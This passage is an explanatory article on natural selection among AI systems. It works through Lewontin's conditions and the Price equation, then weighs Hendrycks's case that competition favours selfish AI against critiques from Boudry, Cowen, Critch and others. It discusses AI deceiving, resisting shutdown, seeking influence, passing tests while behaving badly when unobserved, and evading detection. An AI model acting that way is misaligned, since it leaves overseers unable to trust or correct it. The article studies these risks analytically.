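# Natural selection among AI systems: optimization pressure without a collective optimizer

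## How selection can optimize without an optimizer

Natural selection among AI systems is a change in the make-up of a population of AI systems that occurs because some versions leave more copies or successors than others. A version, or *variant*, is an AI system that differs from others in some trait its successors can inherit, such as its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its prompt, its memory or its tools. This matters to AI safety because a trait can spread even though no person chose it and no machine pursued it. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition will spread selfish and power-seeking traits in particular. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, built a model in which conditions determine whether selection favors or works against AI that helps people. Both arguments rely on evolutionary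 theory that biologists developed long before it was applied to software.

### Lewontin's conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin wrote what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of that theory. According to Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, a population evolves by natural selection while three things hold:

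1. Individuals differ in form, physiology or behavior (variation).
2. Individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* presents this alongside Lewontin's 1978 restatement, in which offspring inherit the trait rather than fitness. The later wording is easier to apply to software because an engineer can check directly whether the successor has the trait.

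Suppose a company runs a thousand instances of a customer-service agent. Nine hundred answer and stop. The other hundred have an extra line in their prompt that makes them end each answer with a question, which keeps the customer talking. Every night a scheduler replaces old instances with new ones, and it most often copies the prompts of the instances that logged the most conversation time. The extra line spreads because the prompts vary, the scheduler copies them whole, and prompts with the line are copied more often. Nobody at the company asked for agents that prolong conversations, and no agent needs anything like a wish to be copied.

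*Fitness* here means the expected number of copies or successors that a variant leaves, so the question-asking agents may be fitter even if they are worse at customer service. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, measures fitness by the computing resources that people allocate to a program's descendants, which is roughly equivalent where computing power limits how many copies can run. A *lineage* is a variant together with all its copies and successors, so the prompt with the extra line, tonight's copies of it and next month's edited versions form one lineage.

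Lewontin's conditions don't specify a mechanism of inheritance or require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster, as Lewontin pointed out. The conditions apply to anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its differences. Such an entity is called a *unit of selection*, and it need not be an organism. Lewontin described experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA molecules in a test tube with the enzyme that copies them. In the presence of a chemical that interferes with copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates the mutant gains more than a thousandfold on the original in 41 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled once a minute and the mutant had no advantage. A variant's fitness therefore depends on its environment, and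 a strand of RNA can be very fit without having any aims.

Selection can act on several units at once, and in opposite directions. In one mutant of the mold *Aspergillus*, abnormal particles inside the cell multiply faster than normal ones, but a mold left with only abnormal particles dies. Similarly, the extra line in the customer-service case could spread among the agents inside a company while companies with tiresome agents lose their customers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* gives the usual names, *replicator* for the thing that gets copied and *interactor* for the thing that deals with the environment. The prompt is a replicator. The running agent, with its weights and tools, is the interactor, and its conversations determine how often the scheduler copies the prompt.

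The three conditions don't guarantee that a trait will spread. One problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the philosopher Samir Okasha, is that even if a trait goes with having many offspring and parents resemble their offspring on average, the parents with the most offspring may not be the ones whose offspring resemble them. This would happen if an engineer later rewrote the copies of the question-asking agents that had the most copies, and left intact only the copies of agents that had few. Okasha's remedy is to require only that the number of an individual's offspring correlate with the average trait *of those offspring*.

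### Selection and control

An outcome can look intended for two reasons. An agent may have foreseen it and chosen means to reach it. Or many variants may have appeared and most of them disappeared, so that in hindsight whatever the survivors have in common looks like someone's goal.

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) proposed a closely related distinction between two kinds of optimizer, selection and control. A *selection* process produces candidates, gets feedback on how good each one is, and tries again. Demski's main example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly proposes and scores solutions to a problem before it outputs a single answer. The simplest selection process is a filter, which accepts some items and rejects others once. Natural selection is much more powerful because it filters repeatedly.

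A *control* process follows only one path through the world. A heat-seeking missile steers by its sensors and can't repeat the flight to test whether another turn would have been better. The target it hits is small compared with all the places it could have gone, but those other flights never happen, so any measure of how well it optimizes depends on assumptions about what the alternatives were.

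Control in this sense doesn't require foresight, since even a thermostat is a controller. A controller can also use selection. A chess program is a controller because it has to get each move of a real game right, and it chooses each move by searching through thousands of possible moves, which is selection. Selection can also produce controllers, and evolution has produced very good ones. A population of AI agents can likewise undergo selection while every agent in it plans ahead for itself. The argument from selection removes the need for a planner only at the level of the population. Whether a population could also be a group agent with its own goals is a separate question.

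Demski was not fully satisfied with the distinction between selection and control. If only the final output matters in selection, while every step matters in control, then evolution looks much more like control, even though it is plainly selection. Demski came to suspect that the two words describe ways of analyzing a system more than kinds of system. The worry also applies to deployed AI. A bad variant of the customer-service agent talks to real customers before it disappears, so its trials can do harm, unlike the trials inside an annealing algorithm.

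### The Price equation

The population geneticist George Price found an exact way of keeping the accounts. In words, the change in a population's average trait equals a part due to selection plus a part due to differences between parents and their successors. In the form that Harris derives, it reads

$$\Delta\bar z=\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{f}{\bar f},\,z\right)+\sum_n x_n^{\mathrm{sel}}\,(z_n'-z_n).$$

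Here $n$ labels the variants, $x_n$ is variant $n$'s share of the population, $z_n$ is its trait value and $f_n$ is its fitness. A bar marks a population average. The variant's share after selection is $x_n^{\mathrm{sel}}=x_nf_n/\bar f$, and the average trait value among its successors is $z_n'$.

The equation follows from subtracting the old average, $\sum_n x_nz_n$, from the new one, $\sum_n x_n^{\mathrm{sel}}z_n'$. The difference splits into $\sum_n(x_n^{\mathrm{sel}}-x_n)z_n$, which is the covariance, and the sum on the right of the equation. The covariance measures how much the trait and fitness vary together in the present population.

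Now take the thousand agents, a tenth of which carry the extra line. Let $z=1$ for carriers and $z=0$ for the rest, so that the average of $z$ is simply the carriers' share. Let carriers have fitness 1.2 and the others 1.0, and suppose every copy is exact, which makes the second term zero. Then

$$\bar f=0.1\times1.2+0.9\times1.0=1.02,$$

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{0.1\times0.9\times0.2}{1.02}\approx0.018.$$

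The carriers' share rises from 10 to about 11.8 percent in one generation. A direct count gives the same answer. The 100 carriers leave 120 copies and the 900 others leave 900, so carriers make up 120 of 1,020, or about 11.8 percent.

Later generations are quicker to calculate from the ratio of carriers to non-carriers, which starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation. Carriers reach half the population when $1.2^t=9$, after about 12 generations, and about 90 percent after 24. If the scheduler runs nightly, 24 generations take less than a month.

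The carriers' share grows at an uneven pace, although their advantage is constant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the covariance is largest at intermediate frequencies, because the population varies most there. Carriers gain 1.8 percentage points in the generation that starts at 10 percent, 4.5 points in the one that starts at 50 percent, and 1.5 points in the one that starts at 90 percent.

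The calculation used only the starting share, the two copying rates and the assumption that copies are exact. It did not use any goal, plan or forecast of the agents, the scheduler or the company. But it does not rule these out either, because the equation is an identity that holds whatever the reason for the carriers' higher fitness. An agent that schemed to get itself copied would produce the same figures as one that merely asks a lot of questions. Both would be *self-propagating variants*, which are variants whose traits raise their own rate of copying or continued use.

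The second term matters when copying is inexact. Suppose that one in ten copies of a carrier loses the extra line, perhaps because an update overwrites part of the prompt. The first generation's gain shrinks from 1.8 percentage points to about 0.6, and the share climbs only to 40 percent and stays there. In each generation after that, selection raises the share to 44.4 percent and faulty copying brings it back to 40.

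### Why average fitness need not rise

It is natural to suppose that selection at least makes a population fitter on average. The statistician Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection", from 1930, seems to guarantee it. In the Price equation, let the trait be fitness itself. If there is no mutation, meaning that successors have exactly their parents' fitness, Harris obtains

$$\Delta\bar f=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\bar f}\ge 0.$$

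Variance is never negative, so average fitness rises until only the fittest of the original variants remain. With exact copying, the average among the thousand agents rises from 1.02 to about 1.024 in the first generation and then approaches 1.2.

This guarantee does not hold when there is mutation. If the population instead starts with only carriers, and one copy in ten loses the line as before, average fitness falls from 1.2 to 1.18 in one generation and then drifts down towards 1.08, even though a carrier still makes more copies than a non-carrier in every generation.

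Price (1972) gives a second reason for caution in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, where he argues that biologists had misread Fisher for forty years. Fisher's theorem covers only the part of the change in fitness that selection causes directly. Fisher attributed the rest to the environment, in which he included the make-up of the population itself. Selection always improves a species for the conditions of an instant ago, but those conditions keep changing, so fitness may well fall overall. For example, the agents' extra question could lead to longer conversations while it is a novelty, but drive customers away once every agent asks one.

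Nor does the variant with the highest fitness always win. Picture each possible design as a point on a map, with its fitness as the height of the ground. On a tall, narrow peak the slightest alteration sends a variant's offspring down the slope, while on a low, broad peak most altered offspring do about as well as their parents. Harris works this out for bell-shaped peaks and random mutations. A lineage on such a peak grows in the long run by the factor

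$$\lambda=f_{\max}\left(\frac{\sqrt{r^2+4}-r}{2}\right)^{d}$$

per generation, where $f_{\max}$ is the height of the peak, $d$ the number of dimensions in which designs can vary, and $r$ the ratio of the typical mutation's size to the peak's width. Take two dimensions. A peak of height 2 that is only as wide as a typical mutation gives $\lambda\approx0.76$, and the lineage shrinks. A peak of height 1.2 that is ten times as wide gives about 1.09.

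Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and Wilke and colleagues showed it in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001). Their organisms were small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. The team evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the pairs, the dominant type from the low-rate population copied itself more than one and a half times as fast as its counterpart. When the team had the two types in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates, the slower copier always won once the rate was high enough. Wilke described this to Caltech as trading replication speed for robustness.

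Among AI agents, the narrow peak might be a prompt that works very well but stops doing so if someone changes a single word. The model of small random steps applies only partly to AI, because a system that designs its own successor can change almost everything in a single generation. Harris therefore replaces the landscape with a different model.

### Two meanings of drift

People who worry about AI often say that the behavior of systems may "drift". When selection is the cause, this report calls it *selection-driven drift*, meaning gradual change in one direction because the variants further along in that direction leave more successors. This is nearly the opposite of *genetic drift* in biology, which is change by chance that favors no trait over another.

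The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* uses an urn of colored balls to distinguish selection from drift. Picking balls by their color is discriminate sampling, which corresponds to selection, while drawing them blindfolded is indiscriminate sampling, which corresponds to drift. A large blind sample will have nearly the same mix of colors as the urn, but a small one may look quite different, and over repeated draws the proportions change at random. In the account the encyclopedia takes from Beatty and Millstein, the distinction depends on whether heritable differences play any causal part in who reproduces. The outcome alone doesn't settle this, because chance can make a useless trait common.

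Chance is easier to mistake for selection when the population is small. If the company rebuilds the fleet from ten of its thousand agents, chosen at random, there is a 35 percent chance that the extra line disappears, however fit its carriers were. If each new generation consists of 100 agents copied from parents drawn at random, a share that starts at 10 percent will typically move by about 3 points in a generation without any selection. That is more than the 1.8 points that a 20 percent advantage in fitness produced above.

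### Origins of the idea

The idea that machines might evolve is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. Samuel Butler set it out in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, dated 13 June 1863. He traced the pocket watch back to its ancestors, the clocks of the thirteenth century, and argued that usefulness to people had shaped machines as natural selection shapes living things. He expected machines to become the superior race but to treat humans kindly, because they would depend on humans to reproduce. He still ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed. Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, discussed computer viruses as an example of something alive or nearly alive. The viruses of the day copied themselves, but random changes to their code almost always broke them, and they evolved mainly because programmers rewrote them. Farmer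 and Belin called the general pattern symbiotic and Lamarckian, after Lamarck's theory that animals pass on traits they acquire in life, because one species would deliberately edit the inheritance of another to the benefit of both. They expected artificial organisms that reproduce and evolve to appear within fifty to a hundred years, and thought these organisms would become able to do the editing themselves as they grew more intelligent.

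## The argument that competition will favor power-seeking AI

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization. Unlike Butler, he expects that AI systems will eventually stop needing people, and that competition will by then have spread the ones that are bad for us. He thinks the most influential AI systems will tend to be selfish, a word he applies to deception, resistance to being switched off, and *power-seeking*. Power-seeking is behavior that gains or keeps resources, access or influence, whether an agent plans it or does it out of habit.

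Hendrycks builds the argument from two claims: natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior, and it may become a dominant force in AI development. Between them they contain several steps that could fail separately:

1. AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions.
2. Competition among companies and among militaries makes this selection strong enough to outweigh the safety measures that developers would otherwise take.
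3. Selection under such competition favors selfish traits over traits that benefit people.
4. The mechanisms that sustain cooperation among animals and among people will not protect people from AI systems far more capable than they are.
5. Therefore the AI systems with the most influence will tend to be selfish.

He thinks this outcome likely but avoidable, since unprecedented global coordination could end the competition that drives it.

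### Support for the premises

AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. They vary because companies, armies and individuals adapt them for different purposes. Later systems resemble earlier ones because developers modify old versions and agents imitate one another. Even a model trained from scratch reuses architectures, data and training environments. Some systems also spread further than others, just as some web browsers did. Chrome displaced Internet Explorer even though Microsoft had stopped users from removing its own browser, and Microsoft's later browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

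Hendrycks lists ten kinds of things that evolve in this sense. Besides organisms they include languages, legal systems, musical genres and memes, which are units of culture that people pass on. The other five are:

| Unit | What varies | How it persists | Which ones spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific theories | Assumptions and evidence | Publication and teaching | Accurate, simple and useful theories |
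| Political parties | Ideologies, strategies and candidates | Successors, members and media | Parties with appeal, votes and donations |
| Car designs | Engines, bodies and energy sources | Patents, blueprints and earlier models | Reliable or economical designs |
| Computer programs | Algorithms, languages and parameters | Reused code and libraries | Fast, efficient or user-friendly programs |
| AI agents | Algorithms, data and computing resources | Adapted versions and learning from other AI | Accurate, cheap or self-preserving agents |

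This list is long, so the first premise alone implies little about danger. Musical genres, for example, evolve without threatening anyone. Hendrycks acknowledges this and points out that many evolving things are not agents, cannot exist without people, or hardly compete with them. AI agents could be an exception on all three counts. But then the danger depends on what AI agents can do and which of them spread, and we can't infer either just from the fact that they evolve.

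Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, sees some merit in the evolutionary argument but doubts that the usual conditions for natural selection are met, such as large populations of variants, a steady supply of truly new variation, and a life cycle of reproduction and death. Most of these gaps would weaken selection rather than rule it out, so they count mainly against the second premise, that selection will be strong.

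Hendrycks supports that premise with a short history of AI. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov by following explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Two decades later AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself, was stronger but much harder to understand. Language models then showed abilities that their developers neither wanted nor foresaw. At each stage developers gave up some transparency and control for performance, because their rivals would have done so anyway. Hendrycks also imagines military leaders who see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their weapons if they give AI more autonomy, but certain defeat if only the enemy does. They may well take the risk, even if losing control could mean the end of humanity.

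The history is good evidence that competition can erode transparency, but weaker evidence that it erodes obedience. AlphaZero is opaque, but it still plays chess when someone asks it to. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry similarly notes that people have selected chess programs for ability for decades without making them any harder to control. He also cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that AI companies are racing to build better-aligned models because buyers want them. Chess programs are a limited comparison, though, since nobody gives them a bank account or the power to hire and fire staff. Hendrycks expects companies to give both to AI agents that have performed well for long enough.

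His case for the third premise begins with two companies. One tells its agents never to break the law, and the other tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents have all the same options plus illegal ones, so they will do better whenever breaking the law would help. He also argues that a business is more likely to keep an AI built into its daily operations than one that is easy to switch off. An agent may also do well by only appearing useful, because people reward answers they believe. Finally, an agent with more influence can do more of what its owner wants, which encourages the owner to keep it and others to adopt it.

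How well the rule-breakers do depends on how often they are found out. Suppose that breaking rules gives an agent 10 percent more copies, but that the company detects a fraction $q$ of the rule-breakers in each generation and deletes them before they leave any. If honest agents have fitness 1, the rule-breakers have fitness

$$f=1.1\,(1-q).$$

The rule-breakers' fitness is greater than 1 only if the detection rate $q$ is below about 9 percent. At a detection rate of 5 percent, their fitness is 1.045 and they spread. At 15 percent, it is 0.935 and they die out. Having more options is an advantage only if the penalty for using them is small or rare, so the same competition can favor either kind of agent.

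Hendrycks defends the fourth premise by examining why animals and people cooperate. Reciprocity works while each side has something to offer, and he doubts that people will have much to offer AI that surpasses them at everything. He compares this to how rarely people cooperate with ravens. Kin selection favors cooperation between individuals that share heritable information, and AI systems share more of theirs with each other than with us. Group selection can make groups kind to their members and vicious to outsiders, as it has with chimpanzees. He also doesn't want to rely on AI becoming more moral as it becomes more intelligent, because that would help only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems that know them also act on them.

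Most of this argument concerns AI that no longer depends on people. Today's AI companies need paying customers, and their models need electricity that people supply, so reciprocity still favors some cooperation with people. How long that lasts depends on how quickly the dependence ends, which we cannot predict from evolutionary theory.

### Selection and planning

An older and better-known argument that AI will seek power does not involve evolution. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described "basic AI drives", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned them into the *instrumental convergence* thesis. It holds that certain means are useful for almost any final goal, so many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Estep summarizes these means as self-preservation, keeping one's goal unchanged, self-improvement, better technology and more resources. The computer scientist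 Stuart Russell illustrated self-preservation with a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it is dead.

This argument requires an agent that has a goal and understands enough to see that power would serve it. Even a single AI with no rivals or copies could reason its way to seizing resources. The argument from selection requires a population of variants, but none of them has to want anything, as with the customer-service agents.

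The arguments from instrumental convergence and from selection therefore have different weak points. Estep objects to the first, arguing that today's language models have no fixed final goal but serve the passing goals of millions of users. If he is right, such a model has little reason of its own to seek power, but people could still copy the more power-seeking models more often. A company could remove selection by keeping a single model and never letting that model's behavior affect what the company built next, but it would still have to worry about what the model was planning.

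Hendrycks calls his alternative *fitness convergence*, and its predictions differ slightly. Power is useful for many goals, but hoarding it can lower fitness. An agent that spends its resources on helpful successors may leave more descendants than one that keeps them. Hendrycks notes that elephants evolve to be smaller and weaker where they have no predators. He also thinks that Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an AI that aims only to make as many paperclips as possible, would fare badly among less single-minded rivals. So even if selection makes AI selfish in Hendrycks's sense, it may not make it power-seeking. Anyone who predicts power-seeking also has to show that it increases fitness in the AI's environment.

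### Influence-seeking, the production web and gradual disempowerment

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano combined selection and planning in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). He argued that training searches through a vast number of possible policies, or ways of behaving, and keeps those that score well. Once it reaches policies that understand the world, some of them may seek influence for its own sake. These would also score well, because doing what people reward is a good way to gain influence while people are in charge. Christiano did not claim to know how often training would find such policies. On his argument, selection could favor influence-seeking during training, before a model reaches any market. Good test results might also not be reassuring, because a policy of this kind has a reason to pass the tests.

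In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described processes that tend to run to completion regardless of who carries out each step. His account leaves out the question of what any single AI wants. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives.

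His main example for AI is the "production web". Software companies release tools that automate management, and companies that don't use them fall behind. The most automated companies trade with one another faster than banks and regulators can follow, and one of them builds software that improves the tools. Goods become cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to show in court that anyone has been harmed. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

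Critch then retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves to avoid falling behind. The ending stays the same because the competitive pressure to produce works like a control loop that corrects deviations. He does not treat this process as an agent because he thinks that would confuse more than it explains. He concludes that changing one company or one AI may achieve little, because others will take over its role, and that people would also have to reduce the pressure or replace it with more cooperative arrangements. He does not think all such processes are bad, and he endorses a proposal for competition among private regulators, which he hopes would protect people just as persistently.

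The competitive pressure Critch describes resembles selection among companies but has fewer requirements. A company can automate because its managers anticipate this pressure, even if no variant leaves more successors than another. The process still requires an economy in which the most efficient companies usually win. One reader who praised the post found this assumption too strong, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can rebel.

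Christiano also asked Critch where a company run by aligned AI would depart from the interests of its shareholders, who need oxygen too. The story suggests two answers. One is that the companies were never quite aligned. Critch writes that they seem to maximize production, but that their true objectives lie in opaque networks of parameters that their makers tuned for productive business practices. In that case, the disaster begins with a familiar failure to align individual systems, and better alignment would help prevent it.

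The other answer is that each company could serve its owners and still contribute to a result that none of them wants. In one version of the story, countries that regulate strictly must loosen their rules or lose significance. Hendrycks gives the example of fishers who know that the fish are running out but who each still gain by fishing, because stopping alone would not save the stock. This answer makes Critch's process distinct from ordinary misalignment, but it also assumes that shareholders with capable and loyal AI advisers would be unable to agree on limits, even when their lives depended on it.

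*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason why people might lose control without any AI seizing it. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less need to keep people content, and votes and purchases may not be enough to constrain them. These losses of influence can reinforce each other, for example when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to shape the law. Unlike Hendrycks's argument, this one does not assume that the AI systems are selfish, because an obedient AI that replaces a worker also reduces that worker's bargaining power.

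Estep argues that people pursue, on AI's behalf, nearly all the instrumental aims that Omohundro and Bostrom expected AI to pursue for itself. AI companies protect their models from attack, guard the weights, improve the models and acquire ever more chips and energy for them, so a model benefits without pursuing any of these aims. Estep reports that by May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged into its codebase. He expects such steps to transfer a growing share of decisions to AI, possibly all of them. This fits the argument from selection well, because variants whose owners invest most in them will tend to leave the most successors, but it makes "power-seeking" a poor description of what the AI is doing.

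### From "selected" to "selfish"

The argument depends heavily on the word *selfish*, which Hendrycks defines by behavior. Selfish behavior increases an individual's own propagation, often at the expense of others, and the individual doesn't need to intend or understand this effect. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an ant climb a blade of grass so that a grazing animal will eat it, and a lion kills the cubs of other males so that their mother will mate with him.

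By this standard, an AI that automates a job and leaves someone unemployed has often acted selfishly, even if it has no concept of humans. Hendrycks also counts it as selfish when AI pleads not to be turned off, imitates a dead relative, or helps engineers build more capable but less interpretable systems. These behaviors all help AI spread or make it harder to remove.

The definition lets Hendrycks avoid speculating about what goes on inside a machine, but it also makes the third premise too easy to satisfy. If a trait is selfish whenever it raises its bearer's propagation, then every trait that selection favors is selfish, including honesty in a market where people buy honest AI. The premise is substantial only if the propagation comes at people's expense, and then it needs evidence that harming people makes a variant fitter. In the Price equation, that evidence would be a positive covariance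 between fitness and the harmful trait. Competition ensures that fitness matters, but it does not determine whether this covariance is positive.

Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's broad conditions, which also cover dog breeding, to show that AI will evolve. But he relies on what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses the winners, to show that it will become selfish. Dog breeding has often produced meek and obedient animals, because people kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding. Hendrycks had anticipated this objection, arguing that developers under competitive pressure mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices differ little from natural selection. That may be true of some traits, but what keeps a company competitive depends partly on what its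 customers want. We need evidence, beyond a definition of selection, to tell whether people really control which AI systems spread.

The disagreement then turned to who was manipulating whom. Boudry and Friederich observed that cocker spaniel genes could be described as tricking breeders into copying them by giving the dogs floppy ears that people find cute. They considered this description gratuitous because the breeders' taste already explains the ears. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, took the idea more seriously, asking who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar, or cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicant. Boudry answered that this is like saying poodle genes manipulate our preference for cuteness, when people chose poodles for their fluffiness. If AI "manipulates" us only in that way, he argued, the worry is a familiar one about addiction,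 and the people who sell addictive products are to blame. The harm that tobacco companies do can likewise be explained without supposing that cigarettes have interests.

Boudry is right about poodles, since breeders wanted fluffy dogs and got them. The customer-service agents are a harder case, because the scheduler copied prompts based on conversation time and nobody wanted agents that drag conversations out. The company's purpose explains why it had a scheduler, but not why this line of text took over. To explain that, we have to look at how the line affected its own copying. If the people doing the selecting would still approve of a trait after seeing clearly what it does, their preferences explain its success and "selfish" adds nothing. Otherwise, it makes sense to ask how the trait causes its own copying. This test can give a mixed answer for cannabis, since a grower may be pleased with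 a stronger plant while some buyers come to regret it.

Even a trait that fails this test may not be selfish in the sense people fear. Boudry and Friederich call an AI selfish only if its unconditional goals include its own survival, and perhaps its reproduction, whatever its designers want. The extra question in the prompt doesn't give the agents such a goal, so they won't resist if the company notices the line and deletes it. A population can become full of self-propagating variants and still be easy to correct.

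In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry argues that today's language models cannot deceive for selfish ends. A moth whose wings mimic another animal benefits from the deception because its genes spread further when the mimicry works. A deployed language model, he says, has no such stake because its future propagation doesn't depend on how well it deceives. This claim is too general, because when users prefer a flattering model and its developer trains the successor on their ratings, successful flattery affects what gets copied. The feedback may be weak, and the developer may cut it off by training against flattery, but it is the kind of loop that Boudry's definition requires.

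Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that selection by people can go wrong because people judge a complex AI by its outward behavior, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. Boudry grants the risk but points out that until recently every breeder worked this way. Dogs, however, can't work out what the breeder is looking for. Boudry and Friederich agree that an AI with selfish goals might work out what people are selecting for and hide those goals, but they object that this argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain.

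The objection holds if hidden selfishness is supposed to come from a plan to survive selection. It is weaker if training sometimes accidentally produces agents that behave well only when observed. These agents would pass the same tests as honest ones, but that would only make the two kinds equally fit. For the selfish agents to spread, their unobserved behavior would have to get them copied more often, as rule-breaking did in the example above.

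### Cowen's demand for a model

The net effect of these advantages and penalties is hard to judge from verbal arguments alone. In a 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks, who puts the probability of doom above 80 percent, offered only a string of such arguments when economics and evolutionary biology are full of formal models.

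Cowen wanted any such model to include two things. First, people copy and recommend AI that pleases them, so AI will evolve to please, at least for a while. Some people may want ruthless assistants, but most employers don't look for ruthlessness when they hire. Second, people can use the contracts economists study in principal-agent problems, where a principal designs rewards so that a better-informed agent does what the principal wants. If AI systems don't mind risk, people might get the best possible result from them. If they do mind it, they will shirk somewhat but still do a fair amount of work. If they shirk altogether, people may stop investing in them, which would select against shirking.

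The point about pleasing people is the stronger one. Human preferences are a plausible source of the covariance, and Hendrycks's examples mostly leave them out. But an AI can please people without benefiting them, as with flattery. The contracts assume that an AI values what the principal can offer, and Estep's river-like models may not value any reward in a stable way. Harris, and separately Lo and Zhao, have since built formal models of the kind Cowen asked for, and the results depend on the assumptions about who rewards what.

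Cowen also found the anecdotes weak. Hendrycks describes a dog in Paris that got a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine and then started pushing children in, and people in colonial Delhi who bred cobras to collect a bounty on them. Cowen wondered how often anything like the dog story happens and thought the cobra story was probably false. The general point that agents exploit badly chosen rewards doesn't depend on these stories, because Hendrycks also describes an AI in a boat-racing game that kept circling to hit the same three targets and never finished the course. But one case cannot show how often rewards go wrong, or whether people notice in time.

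### What the conclusion requires

For a particular population of AI systems, someone who concludes that competition will put power-seeking AI in charge has to show the following:

- **Inheritance.** The power-seeking behavior differs between variants, and successors inherit it through weights, prompts, memory or something else that developers carry over.
- **Strength.** The differences in fitness are large enough to change the population before chance or deliberate redesign wipes out their effect.
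- **Direction.** Power-seeking variants leave more successors than others, after subtracting those that people detect and withdraw.
- **Disapproval.** The behavior spreads although the people doing the selecting would reject it if they understood it, or else their approval harms others who have no say.
- **Persistence.** The behavior continues when people try to correct it. Otherwise they can delete it, as the company could delete the extra line.
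- **Influence.** The variants with the most copies also control something important. A million copies of a shopping assistant may have less influence than one system that runs a power grid.
- **Weak countermeasures.** Contracts, regulation, customer choice and other AI systems fail to offset the advantage.

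## Checking whether an AI population is evolving and who controls its reproduction

Whether successors inherit a behavior depends on what counts as a successor. The thousand customer-service agents all run on the same weights, so anyone who looked for evolution in the weights would find none, even while the extra line spread through the prompts. To check an AI population, one has to pick a unit and then put the same questions to it:

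1. What varies, and leaves copies or successors?
2. Which traits do the successors inherit?
3. How often does a copy keep the trait?
4. Who sets the standard for copying, and who can stop it?

### The answer depends on the unit

The table below covers six candidate units in the customer-service case. A *fine-tune* is a model whose weights someone has adjusted by further training. An *agent template* is a package of instructions, tools and code that people use to start new agents. A *persona* is a recognizable character that can appear in more than one model.

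| Unit | How variants differ | What successors inherit | Who decides what gets copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Not at all within the company | Everything in a copy; much of the data and design in the next model | The AI developer |
| Fine-tune | Tone, specialist knowledge | Everything, until someone trains it further | The company's engineers |
| Prompt and memory | The extra line, notes on past customers | Everything, until someone edits it | The scheduler, by conversation time |
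| Agent template | Tools and permissions | Whatever each user leaves unaltered | Everyone who downloads it |
| Persona | Manner, favorite phrases | A loose imitation, through shared prompts and training text | Users who share it, developers who collect the text |
| Firm | Products and policies | Habits that staff and rivals imitate | Customers, investors and courts |

If nobody retrains the agents, their weights can't evolve, but their prompts still can. Selection among firms may work against the extra line, but more slowly, because firms fail over years while the scheduler runs every night.

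Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, notes that developers freeze a language model's weights after training, so the model doesn't learn from its users and at most keeps a history of the conversation. That history can be a separate unit. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list prompts, memories, tools, code and adapters (small sets of extra weights) among what can persist from one agent to the next. They cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run and can also update the underlying model. For such a system, the first three rows of the table can't be checked separately. Rana and Singh want regulators to ask "Can this system become a lineage?" before asking how capable it is, and they propose thresholds for answering.

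Sometimes the best unit is smaller than any in the table. In *Darwin's LLMs*, the blogger bturtel argues that the replicator is whichever patterns of weights make a model more likely to be copied, rather than the whole model. This definition is useful when engineers merge two models or copy a feature from a rival, because the feature then has a longer history than any agent that carries it. bturtel also argues that AI can evolve even while it needs people to copy it, since parasites evolve while relying on hosts that other genes built. The unit could also be larger. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, considers whether people and AI could together become a new, higher-level unit of selection.

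Fidelity sets a threshold that differs between units. Suppose that carriers of a trait leave $f$ copies for every copy that others leave, and that a fraction $m$ of the carriers' copies lose the trait. While the trait is rare, it spreads only if

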